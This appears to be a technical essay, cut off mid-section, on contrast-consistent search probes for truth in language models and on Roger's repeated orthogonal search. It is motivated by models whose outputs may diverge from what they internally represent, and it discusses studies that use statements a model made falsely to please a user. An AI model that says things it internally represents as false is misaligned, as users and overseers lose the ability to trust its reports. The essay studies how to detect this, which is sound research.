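# Repeated orthogonal searches for truth probes in language models, and why they keep succeeding

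## Linear probes and the label-free search for truth

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. As it processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers, and simple arithmetic on those numbers often separates true sentences from false ones. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which finds such arithmetic without using labels for which sentences are true. A few months later, in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) ran the search twenty times, each time barring it from everything it had found before, and it kept returning classifiers of nearly the same accuracy. The meaning of this result depends on exactly what the search looks for and what barring it from a solution involves.

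### Activations, directions and projection

A text enters a language model as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, the model computes a vector of numbers called the activation. Roger worked with two models: UnifiedQA, a question-answering model built on Google's T5, and GPT-J, which was trained only to predict the next token. Activations have 1,024 entries in UnifiedQA and 4,096 in GPT-J.

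A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the entries of an activation vector x, adds a constant called the bias, and answers "true" if the total, w·x + b, is above zero. To give a probability instead, the probe passes the total through the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The points where the total is zero form a plane perpendicular to the weight vector w. The probe's direction is w scaled to length one. Doubling all the weights and the bias makes the probabilities more extreme but doesn't move any point to the other side of the plane, so accuracy depends only on the probe's direction and the plane's position.

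Studies have commonly found that probes of this kind can separate true statements from false ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) summarizes the literature as showing that pretrained models linearly encode a simple notion of truth, which it describes as consistency with most of the examples in the training data. A statement can be consistent with most of those examples and still be false.

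Suppose now that an activation has only two entries, and that a probe's direction is w = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The activation (2, 1) has a component of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 along w, and the activation (5, 5) has a component of 7. A probe with its threshold at 4.5 separates them. Projecting out w, which researchers also call ablating it, means subtracting from every activation its component along w:

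x′ = x − (x·w)w

For (2, 1) this gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). For (5, 5) it gives (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8), which is also (0.8, −0.6). The two activations are now identical, so no classifier can separate them. But the operation removes only differences along w. The activation (2.8, 0.4) has the same component along w as (2, 1), so it moves by the same amount, to (1.6, −1.2), and the distance between the two doesn't change.

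Two directions are orthogonal, or at right angles, when the sum of the products of their entries is zero. In the example, the only directions orthogonal to w are (0.8, −0.6) and its opposite. When vectors have 1,024 entries, up to 1,023 other directions can be orthogonal to w and to one another. If v is orthogonal to w, then v·x′ = v·x − (x·w)(v·w) = v·x, so a probe with direction v gives the same output before and after the projection. Requiring a new probe to be orthogonal to an old one therefore allows the same classifiers as projecting out the old direction and training without that constraint on what remains.

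Researchers also routinely project out the direction a probe found, run the model, and treat the change in its task accuracy as a sign of whether the model needed the information. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) disputes this practice.

### Why search without labels

Researchers usually train a probe on activations from statements that people have labeled true or false. Burns and his co-authors wanted to avoid using these labels. They argued that a model trained to imitate human text may reproduce human errors, and that a model trained to produce text people rate highly may output errors the raters cannot detect. The second problem grows as models take on harder subjects, because fewer people can check the answers. If the model still computes internally whether a statement is true, one could read that from its activations instead of relying on what it writes.

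This aim belongs to a wider research problem called eliciting latent knowledge. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes the main difficulty as finding patterns in activations that still work on questions whose answers human evaluators cannot verify. Human labels are a poor guide to such patterns because they fit "this is true" and "a well-informed person would say this is true" equally well. The two have the same value on every question people can label correctly and differ only on the questions evaluators cannot verify. Laurito, Belrose and colleagues (2025), in *CCS-Lib*, a software package for this kind of search, give the same reason for avoiding human labels altogether in some cases, namely to distinguish a model's knowledge from its representation of human beliefs.

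CCS did well enough in its first tests to make the idea credible. It reached a mean accuracy of 71.2% over ten datasets and five models. Burns and colleagues left a sixth model out of the average because it had been trained on most of the test material. Asking the models directly, with their answers rebalanced to half "yes" and half "no", gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels gave 83.7%. On UnifiedQA, placing a block of absurd questions and answers before each prompt cut the accuracy of the direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is weaker evidence than it seems that CCS can separate what a model represents from what it writes, because Burns and colleagues found that a block with correct answers had much the same effect. The drop may therefore come from the oddity of the prompt and have little to do with the model imitating false answers.

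Interest in label-free methods has continued beyond this one. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, including Burns, reports a different label-free algorithm that is competitive with training on human labels on tests of common misconceptions, mathematics and helpfulness.

### Contrast pairs and the loss

Without labels, the search needs some other property that truth has and most features lack. Burns and colleagues chose negation, because "yes" and "no" cannot both be correct answers to a clear-cut question. They completed each question both ways to form a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" (an example from Farquhar, Varma and colleagues' 2023 paper, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*). Exactly one half of each pair is true. The model processes each half separately, and the search collects the activation at the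 last token.

The two halves differ in truth, but they also differ more obviously in that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe that detected only the last word would give every "yes" half a probability of 1 and every "no" half a probability of 0, which is perfectly consistent but doesn't show which answer is true. So the procedure first normalises the halves separately, subtracting the average "yes" activation from each "yes" activation and the average "no" activation from each "no" activation. (Burns and colleagues also rescaled the activations, which they thought less important.) Any weighted sum of the entries then averages zero over each group, so the probe's total averages b in both groups and can no longer be above zero for every "yes" and below zero for every "no". Normalisation guarantees only equal averages, and Farquhar and colleagues say that it removes the difference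 between the two endings only partly.

Write p⁺ for the probability that the probe gives to the "yes" half of a pair and p⁻ for the probability that it gives to the "no" half. CCS looks for the weights and bias that minimise, on average over all pairs, the loss

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Burns and colleagues call the first part the consistency loss. It is zero when the two probabilities sum to one, and it penalises a probe that labels both halves true or both false. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every statement also has zero consistency loss. The confidence loss, min(p⁺, p⁻)², rules out that solution because it is zero only if at least one of the two probabilities is zero. On its own, the confidence loss also has a trivial solution, a probe that labels every statement false. The table gives the loss for a few pairs of probabilities.

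| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The row with 0.4 gives a baseline for judging other probes. A probe that ignores its input and gives every statement the same probability p has a loss of (2p − 1)² + p², or 5p² − 4p + 1. This is smallest at p = 0.4, where it equals 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2. (Roger's footnote misprints the consistency part as (2p² − 1)², but its values of 0.4 and 0.2 are right.) By the method's own standard, a probe whose loss on new questions exceeds 0.2 does worse than one that ignores its input.

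The best blind guess is 0.4 rather than 0.5 because the confidence loss rewards probabilities near 0 and gives no matching reward to probabilities near 1, as the last two rows of the table show. Farquhar and colleagues call this an unmotivated downward bias and use a symmetrical version of the loss, under which 0.4 and 0.6 are equally good blind guesses.

For a linear probe, consistency means that the two values of w·x + b for a pair must be equal in size and opposite in sign, so the plane has to pass between the two activations at the same distance from each (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024, *Truth-value judgment in language models*). Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found that this condition contributed less to accuracy than one would expect. They tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on five datasets on which CCS performs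 well. Average accuracies ranged from 87% to 100% with full CCS, from 81% to 100% with the confidence loss alone, and from 60% to 70% with the consistency loss alone. Accuracy with the consistency loss alone hardly improved when they stopped the probe from answering 0.5 everywhere by ruling out zero weights and directions along which the training data do not vary.

The confidence loss must therefore do more than exclude the answer 0.5. Schouten and Bloem argue that it pulls the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. Along a direction with very little variation, every probability is close to 0.5, so every pair is consistent whether or not the direction tracks truth. Contrast pairs are built in a way that tends to make the feature that flips between the halves one of the largest sources of variation, so a search that favours large variation will often find it. This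 account, which attributes the success of CCS to large variation rather than to the logic of negation, fits the ablation results well.

### The missing bit, and the few that Burns expected

The first two rows of the table both have a loss of zero. If a probe answers every question correctly and with certainty, reversing the sign of its weights and bias changes every probability p to 1 − p. Every answer is then wrong, but the loss is still zero, because (0, 1) is as consistent and as confident as (1, 0). The search can therefore sort the questions into two groups but cannot determine which group is "yes".

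A single labelled question could supply the one bit of information needed to tell which group is true. Burns and colleagues used the test labels, scoring each probe under both readings and reporting the better score. A probe can then never score below 50%, which inflates the scores of untrained probes as well as trained ones. They also sketched a way to identify the groups without labels. If two statements fall in different groups, one is true and the other false, so their conjunction must be false, and whichever group it falls in is the false one. This needs a model that handles "and" reliably. CCS-Lib instead fits an extra scale and offset to the probe's output to avoid the ambiguity.

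The loss leaves more than the sign undetermined. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe based on any yes-or-no feature of the question can reach the optimal loss. Let h be 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, by any rule, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Both parts of the loss are then zero. For example, a probe that assigned probability 1 to "yes" whenever a question mentions an animal would give "Are cats reptiles?" a confident, consistent and wrong answer with zero loss. The theorem shows only that such probes exist. Whether a linear probe can express a given h, and whether training would find it, depends on the model and the data. Still, the theorem means that CCS at best returns a truth-like feature, one that takes opposite values on a statement and its negation whether or not it tracks truth.

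Burns had seen part of this difficulty and thought it manageable. A model that predicts human text might represent both what a human would say and what the model itself takes to be true, and CCS could find either. But he expected there to be few such features, because a model has some use for these two but little use for working out what one particular celebrity would say unless a prompt asks for it. He also expected that a search like CCS could list them all, for instance by finding one and then looking for another that is uncorrelated with it. If one of them is the model's own belief, then, in the words that Roger quotes, "we only need a small number of remaining bits to identify its beliefs".

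Singling out one item among 2ⁿ takes n bits. Burns had in mind between one and three bits, so at most eight candidates, and did not think that even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would make much difference. He also suggested a way to get these bits without labels. On questions too hard for any person, "what a human would say" should be near 50/50, while the belief of a more capable model should be confident.

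Roger's recursive experiment tested this hypothesis. If each feature on the short list had only one direction, a search that could not reuse earlier directions should have failed once it used up the list, but his did not fail in twenty rounds. Burns was counting features rather than directions, however, and for Burns's purposes two orthogonal probes that sort every statement the same way are one feature.

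## Recursive CCS: the procedure and its results

Roger used the name Recursive CCS for his repeated search, in which each new direction must be orthogonal to the earlier ones. He credited the idea to Nora Belrose, a researcher at EleutherAI. How far his results generalise depends on his choices of data, layer and scoring.

### The loop

Recursive CCS takes as input a set of contrast pairs, a model's activations for both halves of each pair at one layer, and a number of rounds K. The loop needs no labels.

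1. Normalise the "yes" activations and the "no" activations separately, as in ordinary CCS.
2. In round 1, run ordinary CCS. Start from random weights, adjust the weights w and the bias b to lower the loss, then scale w to length one and store it as the direction d₁.
3. In round n, lower the same loss, but only over weights that satisfy w·d₁ = 0, w·d₂ = 0, and so on up to w·dₙ₋₁ = 0. Store the new direction dₙ with its scale and bias.
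4. Stop after round K and return the K probes.

The orthogonality constraint applies only to directions, so each probe has its own scale and bias. Neither affects accuracy under the usual way of reading an answer from a pair, which *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) describes. This method averages p⁺, the probability for the "yes" half, with 1 − p⁻, where p⁻ is the probability for the "no" half. The answer is "yes" if the average exceeds one half, which happens exactly when p⁺ > p⁻. Because the sigmoid function is increasing, this is equivalent to w·x⁺ + b > w·x⁻ + b. The bias cancels, so the answer depends only on the sign of w·(x⁺ − x⁻). Accuracy therefore depends only on the direction, whereas the loss also depends on the scale and the bias.

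### Constraint and projection

With one earlier direction, the constraint and the projection allow the same classifiers, and this extends to any number of earlier directions. In round n, the projected activation is

x′ = x − (x·d₁)d₁ − … − (x·dₙ₋₁)dₙ₋₁

The stored directions are orthogonal, so removing one leaves the components along the others unchanged, and the order of removal doesn't matter. Let w be any weights, without a constraint, and let w′ be w after the same subtraction. Then w·x′ = w′·x for every activation x, because both sides equal w·x minus the sum of the products (w·dᵢ)(x·dᵢ).

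For example, let d₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and x = (2, 1, 3). The component of x along d₁ is 2, and removing it gives x′ = (0.8, −0.6, 3). The unconstrained weights w = (1, 0, 1) give w·x′ = 3.8. Their component along d₁ is 0.6, and removing it gives w′ = (0.64, −0.48, 1). Then w′·x = 1.28 − 0.48 + 3 = 3.8 as well.

Every unconstrained probe on the projected data thus has a corresponding probe that satisfies the constraint and gives the same outputs on the original data. Both ways of writing the loop choose among the same classifiers with the same losses. Roger relies on this when he remarks that projecting out the direction CCS found and running CCS again gives round 2.

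A loop written in the projected form has to store w′, not w. The part of w along old directions doesn't affect the probe's output on the projected data, so training can leave any value there, and storing it would break the orthogonality of later rounds. Subtracting the group averages gives the same result before or after the projection, but the order matters when dividing each entry by its spread, so any such rescaling should happen once, at the start.

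The equivalence doesn't guarantee that two runs will return the same probe. The CCS loss is non-convex, so it can have several separate low points, and the random starting weights influence where training ends up. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) therefore describes running CCS several times and keeping the run with the lowest loss as best practice, and uses ten restarts. While trying to make CCS more robust, EleutherAI found that the method's effectiveness can vary widely across runs, datasets and models. This variation matters more for the loop than for a single search, because every round inherits the constraints from earlier rounds.

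### Why CCS alone gives no signal to stop

Training always returns some probe, so the loop can always run another round. A drop in accuracy would be an obvious reason to stop, but measuring accuracy requires labels. Roger had labels for his test questions, but there are none when CCS is used for its intended purpose, on questions that nobody can check. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) runs the same loop with a supervised classifier, so it can stop when a classifier trained on labels does no better than chance.

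The training loss needs no labels, but a low loss doesn't show that a direction tracks truth. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe based on any yes-or-no feature of the question can reach zero loss. Later rounds also have almost as much freedom as the first. In round 20 on UnifiedQA, the constraint rules out only 19 of 1,024 dimensions, and a probe with the remaining 1,005 adjustable weights can fit a small training set by chance.

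A more promising rule would stop when a new probe has a higher loss on held-out pairs than the blind guess of 0.4, whose loss is 0.2. But Roger found that ordinary CCS probes with high accuracy sometimes do worse than the blind guess, so this rule could end the loop in round 1 while accurate directions remain. The loop is certain to end only when it has removed every direction. On UnifiedQA, this happens after 1,024 rounds, when the projection has reduced every activation to zero and no probe can do better than the blind guess.

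### Twenty rounds on UnifiedQA

Roger used a modified version of the code that Burns and Ye had used, because the code they originally released contains major bugs. His first model was the 11-billion-parameter version of UnifiedQA, which has an encoder that processes the question and a decoder that produces the answer. Like Burns and colleagues, he took the activations of the encoder's last layer, which the decoder receives as input. He ran all his experiments with ten random seeds and trained some probes on one dataset and others on all of a model's datasets together.

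Roger used only datasets that the model "can solve", meaning that a linear probe trained with labels on the last layer reaches at least 90% accuracy. With this filter, a failure of CCS can't come from a lack of linearly readable information. But the experiment therefore tests the persistence of truth probes only where truth was already easy to read, and Roger needed labels to identify those cases.

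The filter probably also removed much of the randomness. Schouten and Bloem ran CCS from 30 random starts on each of nine datasets, using the activations of the answer token in Llama 2. On five datasets, accuracy was nearly the same from every start. On the other four, accuracy averaged between 54% and 79%, with a standard deviation of 6 to 14 percentage points across starts. A loop on one of those four could go wrong in any round just because of its starting weights.

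Before running the loop, Roger found that a single CCS probe trained on several datasets together was not significantly less accurate than separate probes trained on each. A direction that works on both film reviews and questions about cause and effect is less likely to be a quirk of one dataset. The main results come from jointly trained probes.

The first round reached 92% accuracy on UnifiedQA, and the second, which could not use the first direction, reached 91%. Over all twenty rounds, average accuracy fell only slightly. Untrained probes with random directions already reach about 75% on some easy datasets, so the search does not account for all of this accuracy. Ten runs of ordinary CCS on a single dataset, each from a different seed, found roughly the same direction wherever accuracy was high, which suggests that the twenty probes are not just a result of random starts.

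Roger concluded that at least 20 orthogonal directions are good candidates for the model's "beliefs". In his summary he gives the number as "more than 20" for most datasets, but twenty rounds can only support "at least 20". The limit to most datasets is also important, because an average over datasets can hide a few on which accuracy falls faster.

Roger stopped after twenty rounds, before accuracy had collapsed, so twenty is a lower bound on the number of accurate orthogonal directions in that layer for those datasets. The loop is also greedy, since each round takes whichever direction lowers the loss without regard to later rounds. Different early directions might allow a longer run, so even a loop that ended at a definite point would give only a lower bound. We can't tell from his figures how far beyond twenty rounds the accuracy would last, because a slow decline could continue for hundreds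 of rounds or become steep after a few more.

Roger describes the orthogonal probes as using completely different information, which is too strong. Orthogonality prevents a new probe from using the component of the activation that an earlier probe used, but the new probe can still use other components that may be correlated with it. He also found that projecting out the mean-difference direction, instead of a direction from CCS, reduces accuracy to about 50% in a single step.

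In a comment under the post, Burns praised the recursive experiment and said that he and his co-authors had never claimed to find a uniquely good direction. The experiment showed that a direction found by CCS isn't unique, at least for UnifiedQA. Burns was more interested in whether the twenty probes classify statements differently, which an accuracy curve can't show.

### GPT-J

The result for GPT-J is weaker, and Roger shows it only as a curve, with no numbers in the text. He writes that average accuracy decreases only slightly over the twenty rounds, "especially on UnifiedQA", which implies a larger loss on GPT-J. He lists CCS probes trained on a single dataset as highly accurate for UnifiedQA in general, but for GPT-J only on the IMDB film reviews.

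Roger took GPT-J's activations from its last layer, which the model uses directly to predict the next token. Another experiment in the same post casts doubt on that choice. When he added a suffix such as "That's right!" after the answer, the accuracy of CCS on GPT-J's last layer fell sharply, while a supervised probe was unaffected. Adding only a full stop changed nothing. CCS was less affected by the distracting suffixes eight layers earlier. On UnifiedQA, suffixes made no difference at either layer.

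Roger's explanation, which he calls speculative, is that the last layer of a next-token predictor keeps mainly what helps predict the next token. A statement's truth often helps with that, but a distracting suffix can change what comes next. He advises against using CCS on the last layer alone in GPT models. His recursive run on GPT-J used that layer, so its faster decline may reflect the layer as much as the model. No recursive run on a middle layer of GPT-J is available to separate the two effects.

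The firmer result thus comes from the less typical model. Roger chose GPT-J because it was closer to the models he cared about, and he suspected that UnifiedQA did well because its training had prepared it for this kind of question. Burns suggested trying encoder or encoder-decoder models that had not been trained on questions and answers, such as the plain T5 that underlies UnifiedQA. That would show whether the many accurate directions come from the encoder or from the question-answering training.

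### Mixtures of probes

In a footnote, Roger adds that a linear combination of two probes from the loop also has low loss and high accuracy if one changes its magnitude and bias. The post doesn't include the experiment behind this claim, which he ran on an old codebase and offered to reproduce if it mattered to anyone. The claim matters because it supports his argument that singling out the right direction takes at least 20 bits.

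Part of the claim follows from arithmetic. Suppose two probes have the accuracies of the first two rounds, 92% and 91%, and a positive total means "yes" for both. The first is wrong on 8% of the questions and the second on 9%, so both are right on at least 83%. On those questions w₁·(x⁺ − x⁻) and w₂·(x⁺ − x⁻) have the same, correct sign, and so does any sum of the two with positive weights. Every such mixture is therefore at least 83% accurate. It will usually do better, because on the remaining questions the probe with the larger weighted total decides, and that probe is often right.

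Low loss does not follow in the same way. Adding two weight vectors changes the size of the totals, and so how close the probabilities come to 0 and 1. It also combines two biases that training had fitted separately. This is presumably why Roger had to adjust the magnitude and the bias. Neither adjustment can change which answer the mixture gives to a question, so the footnote's claim about accuracy holds even without the missing experiment. The only support for its claim about loss is Roger's own statement.

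CCS leaves the sign of every probe open. By the same arithmetic, two probes with these accuracies agree on at least 83% of the questions if their signs match, and on at most 17% if one is reversed, so comparing their answers is enough to align them. A single labelled question then fixes the signs of all twenty probes, as long as later probes remain about this accurate.

A reader of the post asked whether an ensemble of all twenty probes would beat the best one. Roger expected little gain, because a weighted sum of linear probes is itself a linear probe, and he saw no reason for it to outperform one trained with labels. Another commenter objected that averaging often helps on unseen questions because independent errors partly cancel. The size of any gain would therefore suggest how much the probes' mistakes differ, but nobody in the exchange reported trying it.

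### Work on newer models

No one appears to have independently rerun Recursive CCS, either on Roger's two models or on a model from 2025 or 2026, so the twenty-round result still rests on one blog post. The public software doesn't make a rerun especially easy. Laurito and colleagues, including Belrose and Roger, list original and enhanced versions of CCS, a related eigenvector method and supervised probes among the features of CCS-Lib, but no recursive mode. However, several later studies repeat part of the procedure, and their results let us guess what a rerun would find.

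The first round works on recent models, though not every time. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 100 runs of ordinary CCS on a middle layer of Google's Gemma 3, of which 70 reached at least 90% accuracy on held-out basic factual questions. If each round of a loop failed this often, independently of the others, fewer than one in a thousand twenty-round loops would finish without a failure. The user would therefore need to restart rounds and choose among the restarts by their loss, without labels.

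Lampinen and colleagues then tested the 70 good probes on similar factual questions after a long conversation in which the model appears to make strange claims about itself. Many of the probes did worse than chance, although the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 still answered 95% of the questions correctly. Roger tested all twenty of his probes on questions in the format used to train them. Running his loop on Gemma 3 and testing the probes after such a conversation would show whether twenty orthogonal probes fail together or one by one.

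Sadiekh and colleagues trained CCS probes at every layer of a larger set of sixteen models, with between 110 million and 9 billion parameters, to test whether the models separate harmful statements from safe ones. They didn't repeat the search across orthogonal directions within a layer, so their results aren't evidence about how many directions one layer holds.

Schouten and Bloem came closer to recursive CCS in their work on Llama 2, where they replaced the CCS loss with a problem that has an exact solution. For a unit vector n, they measure how much less the sums x⁺ + x⁻ vary along n than the activations themselves. After normalisation, this reduces to the sum of the products (n·x⁺)(n·x⁻) over all pairs. The sum is strongly negative if the two halves of most pairs lie far from zero on opposite sides along n, as they should for a contrast-consistent direction. The best direction is an eigenvector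 of a symmetric matrix, the second eigenvector is the best direction orthogonal to the first, and so on. The method therefore does all rounds of a recursive search at once, with a different objective and no random starts.

It also supplies something like the missing stopping signal. Each eigenvector has an eigenvalue that measures its consistency, so one can see where the values drop. On Amazon product reviews the first eigenvalue stands out, which points to a single contrast-consistent direction. On other datasets the values decline more gradually, and these are the datasets on which CCS depends on its random start. However, a consistent direction may not track truth. On COPA, a dataset about everyday causes and effects, the first eigenvector tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, while the second predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy.

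Another of Schouten and Bloem's results seems at first to contradict Roger's. They computed the first five principal components of the differences x⁺ − x⁻, which are the orthogonal directions along which the differences vary most, and scored each as a classifier for nine datasets and two token positions. In 13 of these 18 cases exactly one of the five components was at least 80% accurate, and in the other five none was. Roger, by contrast, found twenty accurate orthogonal directions in a row.

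The two results are compatible because principal components are uncorrelated on the data as well as orthogonal. If one component's total tracks truth almost perfectly, the next component's total can hardly track it too. Recursive CCS doesn't require its probes to be uncorrelated, so a new probe may give nearly the same totals as an old one. Principal components therefore come closer than Roger's loop to the search for uncorrelated features that Burns had proposed, and usually only one of them is accurate. The models and datasets differ, and five components are few, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

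The recent experiment most similar to the twenty-round one uses labels. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 using statements from several domains, including definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction, ethics and lies the model told to please a user. They trained a supervised probe on all domains together, projected out its direction and repeated the process. The first five orthogonal directions were all accurate in every domain. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a test of lying about insider trading.

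They then searched smaller groups of domains. They removed three more directions shared by the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements, then six shared by all of these except the logical ones, and finally looked for four directions in each domain separately. For definitions this makes 18 orthogonal directions. The last four still separated true definitions from false ones, but did little better than chance on other domains. So a much larger and newer model also has many orthogonal directions that separate true from false statements, at least when the search uses labels, but the last ones found work on fewer domains than the first.

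Roger's joint training on all datasets resembles the first stage of Ying and colleagues' procedure, which favours directions that work on every dataset. In the single-dataset version of his experiment, the loop could move from general directions to ones that work only on that dataset. Accuracy on that dataset would not show the change, but testing every probe in the loop on datasets outside its training set would.

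Ying and colleagues chose the numbers five, three, six and four for their own purposes, so like Roger's twenty they aren't natural limits. Eighteen directions are also a larger share than they seem next to the 8,192 entries in the model's activations, since Ying and colleagues estimate that their data effectively vary along fewer than 100 dimensions.

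## How much of the accuracy the search itself earns

The probe from the second round of Roger's loop answers 91% of the questions correctly, and the probes from later rounds do only slightly worse. Only part of this accuracy is due to the search, because some comes from the scoring rule and some from the activations, in which even an untrained probe can often separate true from false.

### A score that cannot fall below half

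CCS sorts answers into two groups but doesn't determine which group is the true one, so Burns and colleagues scored each probe as max(a, 1 − a), where a is the share of test questions the probe answers correctly. A probe that is right on 30% of the questions scores 70%.

The rule adds little for a probe that guesses at random. Most of the test sets had 400 questions, on which random guessing lands an average of 2 percentage points from 50%, so the expected score is about 52%. The rule adds much more when a probe reads a real feature that happens to be negatively correlated with truth. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) gives an example outside CCS, a classifier that sees only the wording of statements. After training on statements that one number is larger than another, it gets 0% on statements that one number is smaller than another. On the same test, a mean-difference probe that Marks and Tegmark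 published in 2023 got 7% on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 55% on the 70-billion-parameter version. Under the rule for CCS, these three results would become 100%, 93% and 55%, so the only probe that scored above 50% would rank last.

Burns and colleagues applied the rule to each test set separately. If Roger did the same, a jointly trained probe could point in opposite directions on film reviews and on questions about cause and effect, and still score well on both.

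Labels also helped less visibly, because Burns and colleagues used them to balance every dataset so that "yes" was correct for half the questions. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* shows that the method can fail without this balance. The normalisation step may explain why. Suppose that true statements have the value 1 along some direction and false ones −1. If "yes" is correct for 90% of the questions, the "yes" halves average 0.8, and subtracting this average leaves 0.2 for the true ones and −1.8 for the false ones. Nine in ten questions are now close to the threshold, where a little noise can flip the answer. If nobody can check the answers, the questions can't be balanced first.

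### Untrained probes

To measure what training adds, Roger scored CCS probes before training, when their weights were a random vector scaled to length one. On some easy datasets these untrained probes averaged 75% accuracy. Both CCS and supervised probes did better than random probes that scored well by chance, but he concluded that comparing a search's accuracy with 50% is misleading and that future work should compare it with random probes' accuracy.

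Without the scoring rule, random directions would average 50% on any dataset, because a random draw is as likely to produce w as −w, and w is right exactly where −w is wrong. A score of 75% therefore means that a typical random direction is right on about three quarters or about one quarter of the questions, so much of the variation in the activations must correlate with the answer.

A simple model shows how much. Suppose the difference x⁺ − x⁻ is +δ plus noise when "yes" is correct and −δ plus noise when "no" is correct, with Gaussian noise spread evenly over many directions. A random direction picks up only a small part of δ, but it picks up an equally small part of the noise, so the number of dimensions cancels. If f is the share of the differences' total variance that comes from ±δ, a random probe's expected score is

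1/2 + arcsin(√f)/π

This gives an accuracy of 53% when f is 1%, 60% when f is 10% and 75% when f is 50%. So on Roger's easy datasets, truth or something correlated with it would account for about half of the variance. The estimate is rough because real noise isn't spread evenly.

Burns wasn't very surprised. He commented under Roger's post that UnifiedQA should have an especially prominent truth direction because of its training, and that IMDB is among the easiest datasets. He doubted that random probes would do this well on most models and datasets. He also objected to Roger's remark that CCS beats random probes, but "not by a huge margin", because going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts errors fivefold, from 25% to 5%.

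A probe with 91% accuracy makes a little over a third as many errors as a random probe with 75%. This probably understates what the search adds, because the 75% comes from easy datasets and the 91% is an average over all the datasets Roger used. Burns is right that training helps a lot, but 90% accuracy from a probe found late in the series of searches is much less remarkable if a random probe gets 75% than if it gets 50%.

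Random probes don't always score highly in language models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports how well random directions separated evaluation prompts from ordinary user conversations at every layer of six models. Their AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen example of one class gets a higher value than a randomly chosen example of the other, stayed close to 0.5. An average of 0.5 would be expected anyway because the signs weren't flipped, but it is informative that the ten draws hardly differed from one another. The scores may be low largely because the task has no contrast pairs.

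*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) follows Roger's advice by including a random probe as a baseline beside CCS and a supervised probe. It uses the true answers to choose each direction's sign, as Burns and colleagues did.

### Contrast pairs and the loss function

If random directions already do well, a simple method that looks for the largest variation should do better. Burns and colleagues tested this in their first paper. They computed x⁺ − x⁻ for every question, found the top principal component of these differences, and answered each question by the sign of its difference along that direction. Mean accuracy was 70.1%, against 71.2% for CCS on the same five models and ten datasets, so the principal component's gain over 50% was 95% as large as that of CCS. A search for a direction along which the differences form two clusters reached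 70.2%. The principal component trailed CCS by more on UnifiedQA (78.8% against 82.1%) but beat it on RoBERTa (65.7% against 62.1%).

The agreement has a mathematical reason. For any direction w, the variance of the differences splits into three terms, an identity that Schouten and Bloem credit to Belrose and her co-authors:

Var(w·x⁺ − w·x⁻) = Var(w·x⁺) + Var(w·x⁻) − 2 Cov(w·x⁺, w·x⁻)

The first two terms are large when the totals lie far from zero, which the confidence loss rewards. The last adds to the variance when the two halves of a pair have totals of opposite sign, which the consistency loss rewards. So the principal component favours the same properties as CCS without using its loss. Other losses also produce similar probes. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues) introduces a loss that yields nearly the same weights as CCS at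 one setting of an adjustable constant. It also reports tentative evidence of higher test accuracy at a better setting.

But the top component can miss. Schouten and Bloem repeated the comparison on Llama 2 at two token positions. At the answer token, the top component came within a point of CCS on the five datasets where CCS is reliable. At the full stop that follows the answer, it fell almost to chance on three datasets:

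| Dataset | CCS (median of 30 starts) | Top component | Most accurate of the first five components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 92% | 56% | 94% (fourth) |
| Cities and countries | 98% | 51% | 97% (second) |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 53% | 92% (second) |

In all three cases an accurate direction was among the largest sources of variation, but another feature varied more. Picking it out of the five required labels, while CCS found a comparable direction without them. So the loss matters when truth isn't the largest difference between the halves. In the setting that Burns and Roger used, where the last token is the answer, the contrast pairs and the normalisation seem to account for most of the accuracy.

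Comparisons with principal components and random directions measure what is easy to read from one layer's activations. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang's *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* instead compares CCS with the model's own output. It extends the original experiments with early-exit baselines, which take the model's prediction from an intermediate layer rather than the last one, to identify where CCS adds something to that prediction.

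### Right answers from contradictory probabilities

Burns had argued that even when CCS misses a model's beliefs, it finds some truth-like feature. Roger reasoned that a truth-like probe should have a low CCS loss on questions it wasn't trained on, and compared the probes' loss on test questions with 0.2, the loss of the blind guess. The probes' loss was sometimes higher.

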